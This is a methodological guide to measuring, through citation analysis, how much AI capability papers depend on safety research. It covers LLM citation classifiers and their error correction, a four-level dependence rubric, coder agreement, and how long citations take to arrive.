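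None of the twelve models had more than 27 billion parameters, and all are now well behind the best, so these scores are a poor guide to what is possible today. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models write citations, includes a more recent check. Three people labelled 90 citing sentences as supporting, contrasting or mentioning, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct. Gemini 3 Flash's labels matched the majority on 73% of the sentences (a kappa of 0.60) and DeepSeek V4 Flash's on 60% (0.39). An analyst would probably use small, cheap models like these on a large collection, though a stronger model might do better.

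But some of the error would remain with any model, because people also disagree about the labels. On 77 of those sentences, one annotator chose "supporting" for 23% and another for 42%.

The errors also tend to be about whether a citation is a mere mention or something more, which is the distinction that matters most to an analyst who wants to know whether capability researchers took anything from a safety paper. When Liu and colleagues ran both models on about 58,000 citations by human authors, 92% of the models' disagreements were over this distinction. That hardly matters for their own conclusions, which rest on the difference between supporting and contrasting citations. In the check against human labels, Gemini recognised only 64% of the citations that the majority considered mere mentions and labelled the rest as something more.

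### How much the prompt matters

The wording of a prompt can affect the accuracy of citation classification more than the choice of model. Karaca and Eravcı (2025), in *A Large-Scale Dataset and Citation Intent Classification in Turkish with LLMs*, sorted citations from Turkish computer science articles under five labels. When they revised their first prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 52.6% to 85.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 61.3% to 83.9%. These figures may be inflated, because the human annotators saw suggestions from GPT and Gemini models before choosing labels.

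There are few general rules for writing a good prompt. Koloveas and colleagues found that listing the possible labels as multiple-choice options helped a great deal, and 93% of their best-performing set-ups on SciCite used this format. Adding examples to the prompt had less predictable effects. One example per label raised their best model's score on ACL-ARC from 50 to 60, but in Karaca and Eravcı's tests, five examples lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 88.4% to 78.8%.

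Asking a model the same question repeatedly is a weak test of its answer. Simons tried this with GPT-5 on a footnote that Gilbert had used in 1977 to show how fragile citation labels are. The footnote, from Chubin and Moitra's 1975 paper, credits Derek de Solla Price with introducing a distinction that Gilbert and Steve Woolgar then "reiterated". It looks like routine credit, but Gilbert suggested that it could also be a veiled rebuke, since he and Woolgar had not credited Price when they defined the distinction. In 30 runs with the same prompt, GPT-5 always labelled the citation of Gilbert and Woolgar as supplementary, choosing "perfunctory" 19 times and "additional information" 11 times.

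Simons then gave GPT-5 the full text of the papers and asked for five deeper readings of the footnote in each of 90 runs, using six versions of the prompt. Changing the prompt made some readings up to 9 percentage points more or less common. The idea that the footnote was there to teach newcomers appeared only when the prompt had mentioned references meant for students. None of the 450 readings matched Gilbert's, even though GPT-5's output regularly mentioned both the wording and the missing credit. The test covered only one footnote, Simons alone judged the output, and Gilbert's reading isn't necessarily right. Still, the results suggest that a model can give steady answers that consistently omit a reading an informed person finds plausible.

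The analyst should develop the prompt on one set of hand-labelled citations, stop changing it, and then measure its accuracy on a different hand-labelled set. Running a second, differently worded prompt over the whole collection takes little extra work. If the two prompts give very different shares of "uses" citations, the analyst should report both shares.

### Correcting a share for classifier error

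An analyst who knows a classifier's error rates can correct the share of citations it puts under a label. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for imperfect medical tests.

Suppose the analyst wants the true share of citing papers that use a safety paper's method. The classifier's "uses" pile contains two groups. One is the real uses that it recognises, which is the true share multiplied by the sensitivity. The other is the papers that it wrongly labels as uses, which is the rest of the papers multiplied by (1 − specificity). Therefore

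observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives

observed = true × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and solving for it gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the invented example, 200 capability papers cited the safety paper and 12 of them, or 6%, used its score. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.92 would find nine of the 12. It would also wrongly label about 15 of the other 188 as uses, for a total of 24, or 12%. An analyst who saw only the 12% could recover the truth:

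(0.12 + 0.92 − 1) ÷ (0.75 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.04 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 0.06.

The correction halves the estimate, but it doesn't show which 15 of the 24 papers were misclassified. For a single safety paper, it's better to read all 24, plus a sample of the others to look for missed uses. The formula is most useful when there are thousands of citations, too many to read.

#### When raw labels overstate use

Raw labels can also be too low. According to a result in Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the raw share is too high whenever the true share is below

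(1 − specificity) ÷ [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)],

and too low above it. For the classifier in the example, the threshold is 0.08 ÷ 0.33, or about 24%. If capability papers rarely use the safety work they cite, uncorrected labels will tend to exaggerate how often they do.

Trişović and colleagues estimate that counting every citing paper as an adopter would overstate the adoption of foundation models by 160% over the most recent five years they studied, which means that only about 38% of the citing papers had adopted one. Uncorrected labels from a language model overstated adoption by only 22%, but they overstated customization, which is much rarer, by 124%.

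Part of the problem comes from combining mentions. In Trişović and colleagues' hand-checked sample, GPT-4.1-mini wrongly labelled 2.8% of background mentions as use and another 1.8% as customization, a combined 4.6%. If a paper mentions a model ten times, always as background, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false label is 1 − 0.954¹⁰, or about 38%. Under the strongest-label rule, one false label is enough to classify the paper as an adopter. Missed uses are less of a problem because the papers that did adopt a model mentioned it ten times on average, and about three of those mentions showed the adoption. The classifier would have to miss all three to misclassify the paper.

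The analyst needs error rates for pairs of citing and cited papers, not for single mentions, and should check whether those rates rise with the number of mentions. Trişović and colleagues checked this by hand on papers with 1, 3, 5, 9 and 13 mentions, but corrected only for false positives.

#### How uncertain the corrected share is

The corrected share depends on the classifier's error rates, which are also estimated from a sample. Lee and colleagues give a formula for a confidence interval that accounts for both sources of uncertainty. Suppose the classifier labels 12% of 5,000 pairs as uses, and the analyst measured its error rates on 100 pairs that people judged to be uses and 100 that they judged not to be. The estimate is still about 6%, but the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 12%. Adding 900 non-uses to the checked pairs would narrow the interval to between 3% and 9%, while adding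 900 uses instead would barely change it. When uses are rare, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, so the checking should focus on measuring that rate.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) offers a useful model for correcting classification errors and calculating intervals. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers made similar points, with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on 164 hand-checked pairs. Correcting for these errors would have given a negative share when the observed share was lower than the false-positive rate, so the researchers set the result to zero in those cases. To calculate intervals, they resampled whole papers instead of individual pairs. Citations need similar treatment, because several can come from the same citing paper and are likely to share its quirks.

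*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the classifier's sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. If both were 0.55, a change of one percentage point in the observed share would move the corrected share by ten points. In that case, it is better to improve the classifier than to rely on the correction.

The other danger is a checked sample that is easier or harder to classify than the full collection. The sample can safely contain a larger proportion of uses, because the analyst calculates sensitivity only from the uses and specificity only from the rest. But the classifier's error rates must be the same in the sample as in the full collection, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains for the similar problem of estimating how much online content breaks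 a platform's rules. If the analyst checks only clearly written papers from major conferences, the classifier will probably look more accurate than it is on company reports and workshop papers. Checking a random sample from each kind of source avoids this.

### Why intent is not dependence

Even perfect labels would not show which capability papers depend on safety work. In the invented example, "uses" is the correct label for all 12 papers that use the safety paper's score, but only three of them depend on the score for their results.

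Citations of datasets are especially misleading about how much a paper depended on the work it cites. A team may test its new language model on ten sets of questions, one of them from a safety paper on truthfulness. Both ACL-ARC and SciCite would correctly record that the team used the safety paper's work, but the team could probably have used a different set and published much the same paper.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss every citation labelled as background. Liu and colleagues quote a passage from *Superpose Task-specific Features for Model Merging*, a capability paper about combining several trained models into one. Its introduction cites two interpretability papers by Anthropic researchers as evidence that a network's internal representations are combinations of simpler features. That sentence looks like background when read alone, but the next one begins "This phenomenon motivates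 our approach" and explains that adding together features from different models should preserve what each model can do.

Once the second sentence is included, "motivation" is the right ACL-ARC label, and the interpretability work looks important. But according to the first sentence, the two papers validated the hypothesis, which implies that it already existed. The researchers might have got the idea from older work and cited the newer papers as reassurance. Neither a label nor three sentences of context is enough to tell whether they did.

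Intent labels are still a good way to decide what to read. Every pair labelled "uses", "extends" or "motivation" is worth reading closely. So is a random sample of the background citations, because an idea that shaped a paper may get only one sentence there.

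## Separating citations a paper depends on from citations made by convention

Classifying citations by close reading requires a definition of dependence that two people could apply to the same paper and get the same answer. A paper depends on a citation if its main method or result would be missing or materially different without the cited work, and a citation is made by convention if it could be removed without changing either.

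### The removal test

To tell the two kinds of citation apart, the analyst can check which equations, components, experiments or design choices in the citing paper came from the cited work. If none did, the citation was made by convention. Otherwise, the analyst has to work out how much of the paper depends on them.

It helps to write down the citing paper's main method and main result, in a sentence each, before looking at its citations. For every mention of the safety paper, the analyst then names the element that paper supplies and opens it to check that the element is there. Sometimes the element is missing, or the safety paper took it from older work, which is then the real source. Finally, the analyst judges whether the main method or result relies on that element. This is easier when the citing paper includes an ablation, as many capability papers do. An ablation is an experiment that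 removes one component and measures how much worse the system gets. Without one, a fair sign of reliance is that the element appears in the abstract or the list of contributions.

The removal test applies to the paper as written, regardless of whether its authors could have found a substitute. The fraud team's rival score in the invented example is therefore relevant to counterfactual influence but not to this test.

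### Four levels of dependence

Many citations fall between those a paper depends on and those made by convention, so a coding rubric needs intermediate levels. The examples all concern the invented safety paper by Ito and colleagues.

| Level | Decision rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremonial | Nothing loses its source except the citing sentence | An introduction cites Ito and colleagues, among several others, for the remark that deployed models encounter unexpected data |
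| Informative | A specific fact, comparison or secondary experiment loses its source, but the main method and result stand | An appendix reports the finished model's unfamiliarity scores |
| Inspiring | The authors credit the work with a specific idea behind a specific design choice, but they borrowed no equation, component or experiment | The authors write that Ito and colleagues' results led them to design a new training objective, which uses none of Ito and colleagues' equations |
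| Load-bearing | The main method or result loses an element it relies on | Discarding images with high unfamiliarity scores accounts for the whole gain in accuracy |

The coder tries the load-bearing rule first and moves up the table until a rule fits. If a paper mentions the safety paper several times, the pair gets the highest level of any mention. A coder who chooses "load-bearing" also has to write down the element and quote the passage, and if the coder can't name an element, the label is wrong. Under these rules, 188 of the 200 invented citations are ceremonial, nine are informative and three are load-bearing.

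A citation for a design choice can belong to either of the top two levels. If the capability researchers copied a choice that Ito and colleagues made, and the capability paper's main result relies on it, the citation is load-bearing. If the capability researchers came up with the choice after reading Ito and colleagues, the citation is inspiring.

A citation to a safety dataset is informative if the dataset is only one of ten that a team tests its model on, but the paper depends on the citation if its main claim is a record score on that dataset. In the second case, the coder should record that the borrowed element was an experiment, because the safety paper gave the capability researchers a target but possibly no help in reaching it.

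### When authors say a paper inspired them

The inspiring level is the hardest to code. The analyst can look up an equation in both papers, but when one idea prompted a different one, there is nothing to compare, and the only evidence may be what the authors say. This problem arises with the citations of interpretability research in the papers that introduced Hyena and Mamba, two language-model architectures.

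Authors can overstate or understate how much a cited paper influenced them. Zhu, Turney and colleagues (2015) point out in *Measuring academic influence* that authors may feel obliged to call a paper influential because it is popular or respected. Authors may also fail to notice an influence, or prefer not to admit it.

Authors also describe their influences differently in a paper than when someone asks them. For *MUSES*, a benchmark for predicting which literature will shape a researcher's next paper, Pandey, Kwon and Yu (2026) asked authors which earlier works had most directly inspired the central hypothesis or method of a paper they had published. They received replies about 2,295 papers. They also trained a classifier to recognise "generative" citations, where the citing passage describes building on the cited work's ideas, framing or methods. They had usable citing text for 1,640 of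 the works that authors named, and the classifier found a generative passage for only 124 of these (7.6%).

Classifier errors don't seem to explain the gap. Two people reviewed 40 of the named works that had no generative label and found no generative use of any of them in the available passages. In the papers with complete reference lists, 89 of 839 named works (10.6%) weren't cited at all. The labels were still somewhat informative, since other works cited in the same papers received them only 1.8% of the time.

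Computer science and mathematics made up just 4% of the survey cases that Pandey and colleagues analysed, so the numbers could be quite different for AI. The surveyed authors also chose partly from a shortlist of up to eight references, which may have favoured the works on it. Still, the gap is so large that an analyst shouldn't take a bland citation as evidence that the cited work had no influence. Even if the removal test shows that a capability paper contains nothing from a safety paper, its authors may still have learned from the safety paper.

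When a paper does include a statement of inspiration, the best guide to classifying the citation is how specific the statement is. The model merging paper described earlier explains how a specific interpretability finding led to its approach, which is enough to class the citation as "inspiring". A sentence such as "Inspired by recent progress in AI safety, we propose a faster optimiser" names no idea or design choice, so the citation is ceremonial. Inspiring citations should be totalled separately from load-bearing ones, because only the authors can confirm what inspired them, while anyone can check what a paper borrowed.

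### How many citations matter

Several studies have sorted citations in similar ways, and all of them found that most citations were unimportant. In *Identifying Meaningful Citations*, Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni (2015) had an expert give each of 465 pairs of citing and cited papers from research on language processing one of four labels: related work, comparison, using the work, or extending it. They counted the last two as important, and 14.6% of the pairs had one of these labels.

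A second expert labelled some of the same pairs and chose the same one of the four labels 83.6% of the time. The two experts agreed on whether a citation was important 93.9% of the time. If each expert considered 14.6% of the citations important, kappa is about 0.76, which is good.

Zhu and colleagues asked 40 researchers, 30 of them computer scientists, to go through their own papers, 100 in total, and pick out the references that had inspired or strongly influenced the core ideas, "those without which the work would not have been possible". The researchers chose 322 of 3,143 references, which Zhu and colleagues report as 10.3%.

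However, the instructions stated that most papers rest on one to four essential references, and the researchers picked an average of 3.2 per paper. A form that suggested up to ten might have produced a much higher share. The question also included citations that only inspired a paper, so the share that papers actually depended on could be well below 10%.

Other estimates are a little higher. *All Fingers are not Equal* (2016) reports on a few selected papers whose authors judged about 16% of their references highly influential. Zhu and colleagues mention a 2006 study by Simone Teufel and others in which 18.9% of references supplied something essential, such as a definition, a tool or a starting point. Tahamtan and Bornmann list three studies with shares below about 15%, but one, Pride and Knoth's *Incidental or influential?* (2017), reused Valenzuela and colleagues' 465 pairs, so it isn't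 an independent estimate.

None of these percentages should be applied directly to a current capability paper. In *An Analysis of the Impact of Gold Open Access Publications*, Cunningham and Smyth (2024) examined 1.4 million computer science articles and found that the typical reference list is twice as long as it was 20 years ago. If the number of essential references stays at about three, doubling the list halves the percentage that are essential. That percentage may be even lower for references to safety papers, which come from a neighbouring field with different aims.

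### What predicts an important citation

The most reliable clue is how often the citing paper mentions the cited one. Zhu and colleagues tested dozens of clues against researchers' own choices of which citations their papers depended on. A model that used only the number of mentions got an F1 score of 35 out of 100, compared with 10 for random guessing. Their best model also used the number of sections containing a mention, the similarity between the cited paper's title and the main text, and whether the papers shared an author. It scored 42, so it still made many mistakes.

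A cited paper's total citation count was almost useless for identifying whether the citing paper depended on it. A model that used only the Google Scholar count scored 12. A safety paper with thousands of citations may therefore be hardly more likely than an obscure one to have shaped any particular paper that cites it.

Where the mentions appear also matters, because a mention in the methods section suggests that the paper uses the cited work, while one in the related-work section suggests background. Valenzuela and colleagues set each clue to catch 90% of the important citations, then measured its precision, the share of flagged citations that were important. Counting mentions separately for each section gave a precision of 37%, compared with 30% for the total number of mentions.

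The studies disagree about whether similar abstracts indicate that a citation is important. In Valenzuela and colleagues' test, this was the worst of the clues, with a precision of 14%, about the same as picking citations at random. When Pride and Knoth retested three of the clues on the same data, similarity of abstracts had the strongest correlation with importance, at 0.37, compared with 0.28 for the number of mentions.

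Most of this disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Pride and Knoth also got a precision of 14% when they tried to catch 90% of the important citations, but 49% when they tried to catch only the easiest 10%. It therefore makes sense to read a citation closely when the two abstracts are very similar, but not to skip one because they differ. Skipping is especially risky when tracing safety ideas, because a safety paper and a capability paper can have very different abstracts even if one borrowed its central method from the other.

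Findings on self-citation also differ. Sharing an author was among the better clues to a citation's importance in Valenzuela and colleagues' data, which outside experts labeled, but had almost no correlation with importance in Zhu and colleagues' data, where authors judged their own references. Pride and Knoth suggest that authors may be shy about naming their own earlier work as a major influence. Pride and Knoth's dataset has only 61 important citations, and several of the original clues could not be reproduced, so the exact ranking of the clues below number of mentions is uncertain.

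### Semantic Scholar's "highly influential" label

Semantic Scholar marks some citations as "highly influential", but a count of these may include many unimportant ones. The label developed from a classifier by Valenzuela and colleagues, who used it in a search engine for scientific papers. They set it to catch 90% of the important citations, and at that setting about 35% of the citations it flagged were unimportant.

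The rule that Semantic Scholar later adopted is simpler. As Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues (2023) describe it in *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform*, a citation is eligible only if the two papers have no author in common. It then gets the label if any one of three conditions holds:

- The citing paper mentions the work at least three times in sentences that cite nothing else.
- The citing sentence contains a term such as "build upon", "following" or "inspired by".
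- The citing sentence refers to a table or figure, which suggests a direct comparison.

The last condition departs from the research behind the label, in which Valenzuela and colleagues classed comparisons as incidental. The published rule doesn't separate citations that use or extend a work from those that only compare results with it, although Cunningham and Smyth describe the label that way.

For example, a capability paper might introduce a safety benchmark in its experiments section, cite it again beside a table of scores, and mention it once more when discussing the results. That could satisfy two of the three conditions, even if the benchmark is one of ten and the paper would be much the same without it. Ratul, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MasterSet*, a large dataset of citations in AI papers, similarly warn that long comparison tables can mechanically inflate the number of mentions.

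The rule can also miss citations a paper depends on. If a paper cites Ito and colleagues only once, in the invented sentence about discarding images, the citation gets no label, even if the paper's whole improvement depends on the cited work. But the citation in "Following Ito et al. (2021), we resize all images to 224 pixels" would get the label.

Excluding citations between papers that share an author is a particular problem when studying AI companies. If a company's safety researchers develop a training method and the company's next flagship model relies on it, the papers on the method and the model may well share an author, so the citation can't get the label. The exclusion removes some unnecessary self-citations, but also some of the most direct contributions of safety research to capability.

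The share of citations given the label is close to the shares in the hand-labelled studies. Cunningham and Smyth found a share somewhat below 15%, and an older description published by EMBS, a biomedical engineering society, gives 40 million out of more than 400 million citations. But a rule can flag about the right number of citations and still choose many of the wrong ones. The label is useful for deciding what to read first, but it shouldn't be used to count the citations a paper depends on.

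### How far human coders agree

*MUSES* and *MasterSet* both measured how consistently people judge the importance of citations, and got very different results. For *MUSES*, two people independently labelled 300 citing passages. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.78 when they sorted passages into generative, non-generative and uncertain, and 0.72 when they chose among six more specific roles.

For *MasterSet*, six AI researchers judged 510 citations from AI papers, with two to six of them judging each one. They decided whether the citing paper used the cited work as a baseline in its experiments, and rated the work's relevance to the paper's core task and method from 1 to 5. Ratul and colleagues used these judgments to check their labels for "must-cite" papers, the ones a paper can't leave out without misleading readers. Agreement among the judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.46 for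 the baseline question and 0.49 for the relevance ratings. Alpha corrects for chance much as kappa does, but allows the number of judges to vary.

All the judges gave the same answer to the baseline question for 69% of the citations, but the same relevance rating for only 27%. Agreement on relevance varied widely between pairs of judges, with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, ranging from 0.15 to 0.78.

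*MasterSet* is a better guide than *MUSES* to what an analyst of capability papers should expect, because its judges were AI researchers reading AI papers. The *MUSES* coders also had an easier job, since they judged how a passage presented the cited work, while the *MasterSet* judges had to decide how central a work was to a whole paper, from its title and a few extracts. An analyst who reads the full paper and has to name the borrowed element might do better than the *MasterSet* judges, but nobody has tested this.

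Part of the difficulty is that researchers don't agree on what makes a citation important:

| What the citing paper does | Valenzuela and colleagues | Pandey and colleagues | Ratul and colleagues | Removal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares its results with a rival method | Incidental | Not generative | Must-cite | Usually informative |
| Uses a method unchanged | Important | Not generative | Must-cite if it is a key component | Load-bearing if the main result relies on it |
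| Credits an idea but borrows nothing | No label for this | Generative | Not must-cite on that ground alone | Inspiring |

Valenzuela and colleagues would count the three invented papers that filter their images as important, but *MUSES* would not count them as generative because it treats a method applied unchanged as a tool. Shares from these studies therefore measure different things and shouldn't be compared directly.

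Language models don't remove the problem. Ratul and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label about two million citations for $619, and its answers to the baseline question matched the human ones 81.6% of the time. But the model's prompt used a broader definition than the judges' question, also counting sources of benchmarks and core methods. Only about a quarter of the citations in the full dataset received a positive label, so always answering "no" might have scored around 75%. On relevance, the model's kappa with the human ratings was 0.36, compared with an average of 0.48 between pairs of people. Ratul and colleagues consider this acceptable because it is within the range of human disagreement, but that range is wide, from 0.15 to 0.78, so falling within it is easy. Newer models may do better but would need the same check.

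### What an analyst can claim

Kappa is easier to interpret when converted into a number of citations. Suppose two coders each label the same share of citations, *p*, as load-bearing. If one of them has given a citation that label, the chance that the other has too is

*p* + kappa × (1 − *p*).

This follows from the definition of kappa. When both coders use the label equally often, kappa equals (*b* − *p*²) ÷ (*p* − *p*²), where *b* is the share of citations that both coders call load-bearing. Solving for *b* and dividing by *p* gives the formula.

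If each coder finds 10 load-bearing citations among 200, *p* is 0.05. With a kappa of 0.78, the chance that a citation one coder labels load-bearing gets the same label from the other is 0.05 + 0.78 × 0.95, or 79%, so the coders would agree on about eight of the 10. With a kappa of 0.46, they would agree on only about five. Together they would then have labelled about 15 citations load-bearing, about 10 of them chosen by only one coder.

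Even at the lower level of agreement, the analyst could say that roughly 5 to 15 of the 200 citations are load-bearing, and the coders agree that the other 185 aren't. But it would be a mistake to report "10 load-bearing citations" as an exact count, or to treat the difference between a safety paper with 10 and another with 7 as meaningful. At a kappa of 0.78, the range of 5 to 15 narrows to between 8 and 12.

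High agreement among coders shows that they read the text the same way, not that their labels capture influence. The *MUSES* coders agreed well about what passages said, yet such passages accounted for few of the works that authors named as inspirations. The analyst should therefore write, for example, "the paper presents this method as the basis of its own" instead of "this method caused the advance".

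A quoted passage, the matching equation in both papers and an ablation can show that a particular capability paper depends on a particular safety paper, which an agreement statistic cannot. For a small project, it makes sense for two people to code all the citations independently and record their agreement before discussing any. They can then settle their differences over the citations that either coder called inspiring or load-bearing, and publish the evidence for each one so that readers can repeat the removal test.

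## Measuring how long safety work takes to be cited

Reading citations closely shows which capability papers depend on a safety paper, but not how long the safety paper took to be cited. If a safety paper has no capability citations after a year, capability researchers may have no use for it, or they may not have got to it yet. An analyst needs to know the usual delay to judge which is more likely.

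How long a paper takes to be cited depends on who is citing it. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) found that almost all the papers it covered were cited by another paper within five years, but only 30% were cited by a patent. The first patent citation came a median of seven years after the first paper citation. Similarly, a safety paper that other safety researchers cite within weeks may not be cited in capability research for years, so the analyst has to measure that delay separately.

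### Three lags

| Measure | How to calculate it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| First-citation lag | Time from the safety paper's first public version to the first capability paper that cites it | How soon did capability researchers show that they knew of the work? |
| Load-bearing lag | Time from the safety paper's first public version to the first capability paper that depends on it | How soon did a capability result rely on the work? |
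| Median reference age | Median age of the safety papers that capability papers from a given year cite | How recent is the safety work that capability researchers cite? |

In a hypothetical example, Ito and colleagues posted a paper in March 2021. A capability paper cited it in an introduction that June, but the first paper to use its score to discard training images appeared in September 2022. The lag to first citation is three months and the lag to first use is 18 months, so an analyst who reported only the first would make uptake look six times as fast.

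The first-citation lag depends on a single paper, which often shares an author with the work it cites. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (Frachtenberg, 2023) found that self-citations are most common among a paper's early citations and that their share stabilizes after 12 to 18 months. Calculating the lag with and without self-citations therefore helps, as does reporting the time to the fifth capability citation, which a single unusual paper can't change much.

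Analysts calculate the median reference age from the reference lists of capability papers. These lists are complete when the papers are published, so analysts don't have to wait for more citations. But the measure includes only the safety papers on those lists, so it can't show how many were never cited.

### Which dates to use

The lag should be measured from the first public version of the safety paper to the first public version of the paper that cites it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, uses a median of 180 days between submission and publication, with 97 days for papers on scientific reasoning and 231 for papers on education. Mixing preprint dates with publication dates can produce negative lags. If a safety paper appeared as a preprint in January 2023 and in conference proceedings in December 2023, and a capability preprint cited it in June 2023,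 the true lag is five months, but counting from the proceedings gives minus six months.

Publication years are too coarse for measuring citation lag, since papers from December 2022 and January 2023 would seem to be a year apart. The analyst should also check when the citation appeared. If a capability preprint first cites the safety paper in its second version, the lag runs to the date of that version. The late addition also suggests that the safety paper did not influence the original method, and a reviewer may have asked for the reference.

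### Papers that have no citations yet

Recent papers have had less time to be cited. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of a Brazilian AI conference, found that 128 of the conference's 147 papers from 2025 had no citations in May 2026. Among papers at least three years old, only about 12% had none. Most of the 2025 papers will presumably be cited eventually, but their time to first citation is not yet known.

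Statisticians call an uncited paper's lag censored, because the analyst knows only that it is longer than the time since the paper appeared. Leaving such papers out makes uptake look faster than it is, because the recent papers that remain are the ones that were cited quickly.

In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined 106,622 AI conference papers from 2000 to 2024 and found that the average time to reach 25 citations fell from about 1,150 days to about 700. They included only papers that had already reached 25, so a 2023 paper that will take five years to get there is missing from their data, while an equally slow paper from 2005 is included. This censoring can't explain the whole fall, since the steepest part came between 2010 and 2019, and those papers have had years to gather citations. Growth in publishing may explain some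 of the rest.

#### A Kaplan–Meier estimate by hand

In *Time to First Citation Estimation in the Presence of Additional Information*, Nane argues that estimates of the time to first citation should include uncited papers. Nane borrows methods that medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, the best known of which is the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

Suppose an analyst follows five safety papers. Three receive their first capability citations after 3, 6 and 12 months. The other two are still uncited when observation ends, 8 and 10 months after they appeared. The median of the three known lags is 6 months.

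The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses all five papers, each for as long as the analyst observed it. Whenever a first citation arrives, the analyst multiplies the share of papers still uncited by

1 − (papers first cited at that time ÷ papers uncited and under observation just before it).

| Month | Uncited and under observation just before | First citations | Estimated share still uncited |
|---|---|---|---|
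| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 × 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 × 3/4 = 0.60 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 × 0/1 = 0 |

The papers that leave observation at 8 and 10 months don't change the share still uncited when they leave, but they reduce the number under observation at month 12 from three to one. The median is the first time at which that share is half or less. Here it is 12 months, twice the median for the cited papers alone.

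With so few papers, the estimate is fragile. The fall from 60% to zero depends on one paper, and if that paper had also remained uncited, the curve would have stopped at 60% and there would be no median. Load-bearing lags will often have no median, because most safety papers may never receive a load-bearing citation from a capability paper. In that case, it is better to report the estimated share of safety papers that received one within a fixed time, such as two years.

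The method also assumes that papers that leave observation early would later have been cited at the same rate as the others. The papers that leave early are the newest, so this may be false if capability researchers now cite safety work sooner than they used to. Drawing a separate curve for each publication year reduces the problem. Analysts can compare two curves with the log-rank test, which the statistics textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) covers alongside the Kaplan–Meier curve.

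### Correcting for growth in publishing

The number of citations has grown because researchers publish more papers with longer reference lists. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) estimates that total scientific citations grow by about 5% a year. The median number of citations a paper received in its first five years rose from two in the 1980s to nine by the 2000s.

Researchers often compare old and new papers by counting only the citations each received in its first few years. This gives the papers equal time, but *The Memory of Science* (2016) points out that it doesn't remove citation inflation, because researchers make more citations in the later period than in the earlier one.

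The simplest correction is to divide a safety paper's capability citations in each period by the number of capability papers published in that period. Suppose the 200 capability citations to Ito and colleagues' paper arrived like this:

| Year after release | Capability papers published | Citations | Citations per thousand capability papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8,000 | 40 | 5.0 |
| Second | 16,000 | 64 | 4.0 |
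| Third | 32,000 | 96 | 3.0 |

The yearly count more than doubles, but by the third year a capability paper is 40% less likely to cite the work than in the first.

This correction doesn't account for reference lists getting longer. At NeurIPS, the average list grew from about 11 entries in 1987 to about 61 in 2022, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026). If the average capability paper had 40 references in the first year of the example and 50 in the third, Ito and colleagues' share of all references would fall by 52%, from 12.5 per 100,000 to 6. Citations per thousand papers are easier to calculate and enough for most purposes, but analysts should also check the share of references when the period is a decade or longer.

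Growth in the number of capability papers also shortens the first-citation lag. If one capability paper in a thousand cites a given safety paper, the first citation will take five months on average when 200 capability papers appear each month, but only one month when 1,000 do, even though capability researchers are no more interested in the safety paper. To correct for this, the analyst can count how many capability papers appeared before the first one that cited the work, which averages about 1,000 in both cases.

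### Measured lags and recency bias

The measurements below cover computing and AI research in general, so they give only a rough idea of how long capability papers take to cite safety papers.

Frachtenberg followed 2,088 papers from 2017 conferences on computer systems for five years. After six months, 1,191 (57%) had no citations. The number fell to 503 after a year, 227 after 18 months and 32 after five years. The median first-citation lag was therefore between six and 12 months, and censoring hardly affects it because so few papers remained uncited. This lag counts citations from any source, and a lag that counts only citations from capability papers will usually be longer.

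*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) comes closest to measuring how long work takes to be used rather than only mentioned. It separates papers that used a language model in their methods from those that only mentioned it. Among 62 models, use peaked about 4.0 years after release for those from 2019 and 1.5 years after release for those from 2023. Each later release year was associated with a 27% shorter time to peak. Trišović excluded models whose use was still rising, which can exaggerate the trend. When the analysis included only models with at least four years of data, the figure dropped to 18% a year, so the peak seems to be coming sooner, though perhaps not as quickly as the main result suggests. Research ideas may also spread more slowly than models that anyone can download.

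Reference lists show a similar preference for new work. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 71,500 language-processing papers and found that 62% of the works they cited came from the previous five years. Cited works were most often one year old, and beyond that age the number of citations halved about every four years. The share of references at least ten years old reached about 30% in 2014, then fell to about 17.5% by 2021.

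Later studies found the same tendency in other parts of AI. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that industry-funded papers cited increasingly recent work between 2018 and 2022. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) examines research on reward models, which learn to score an AI system's answers, and reports that 62.2% of the references in 2025 papers were less than two years old. The median age was therefore under two years. A few much older references raised the mean to 3.6 years, so the median is a better guide to what researchers typically cite.

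#### Is it bias or growth?

Researchers disagree about whether AI authors neglect older work or have more new work to cite. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, found that the mean age of references in four AI fields fell from more than 12 years in 2013 to less than seven in 2022, while it barely changed in other parts of computer science. They attribute the fall to how quickly AI fields grow and produce new results.

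A simple model shows how strong the effect of growth can be. Suppose a paper's chance of receiving a citation halves every *A* years as it ages, and the number of papers published doubles every *D* years. Then

median reference age = 1 ÷ (1/*A* + 1/*D*).

If *A* is six years and the field isn't growing, the median is six years. If the field doubles every three years, the median falls to two years, even though authors treat older papers as before.

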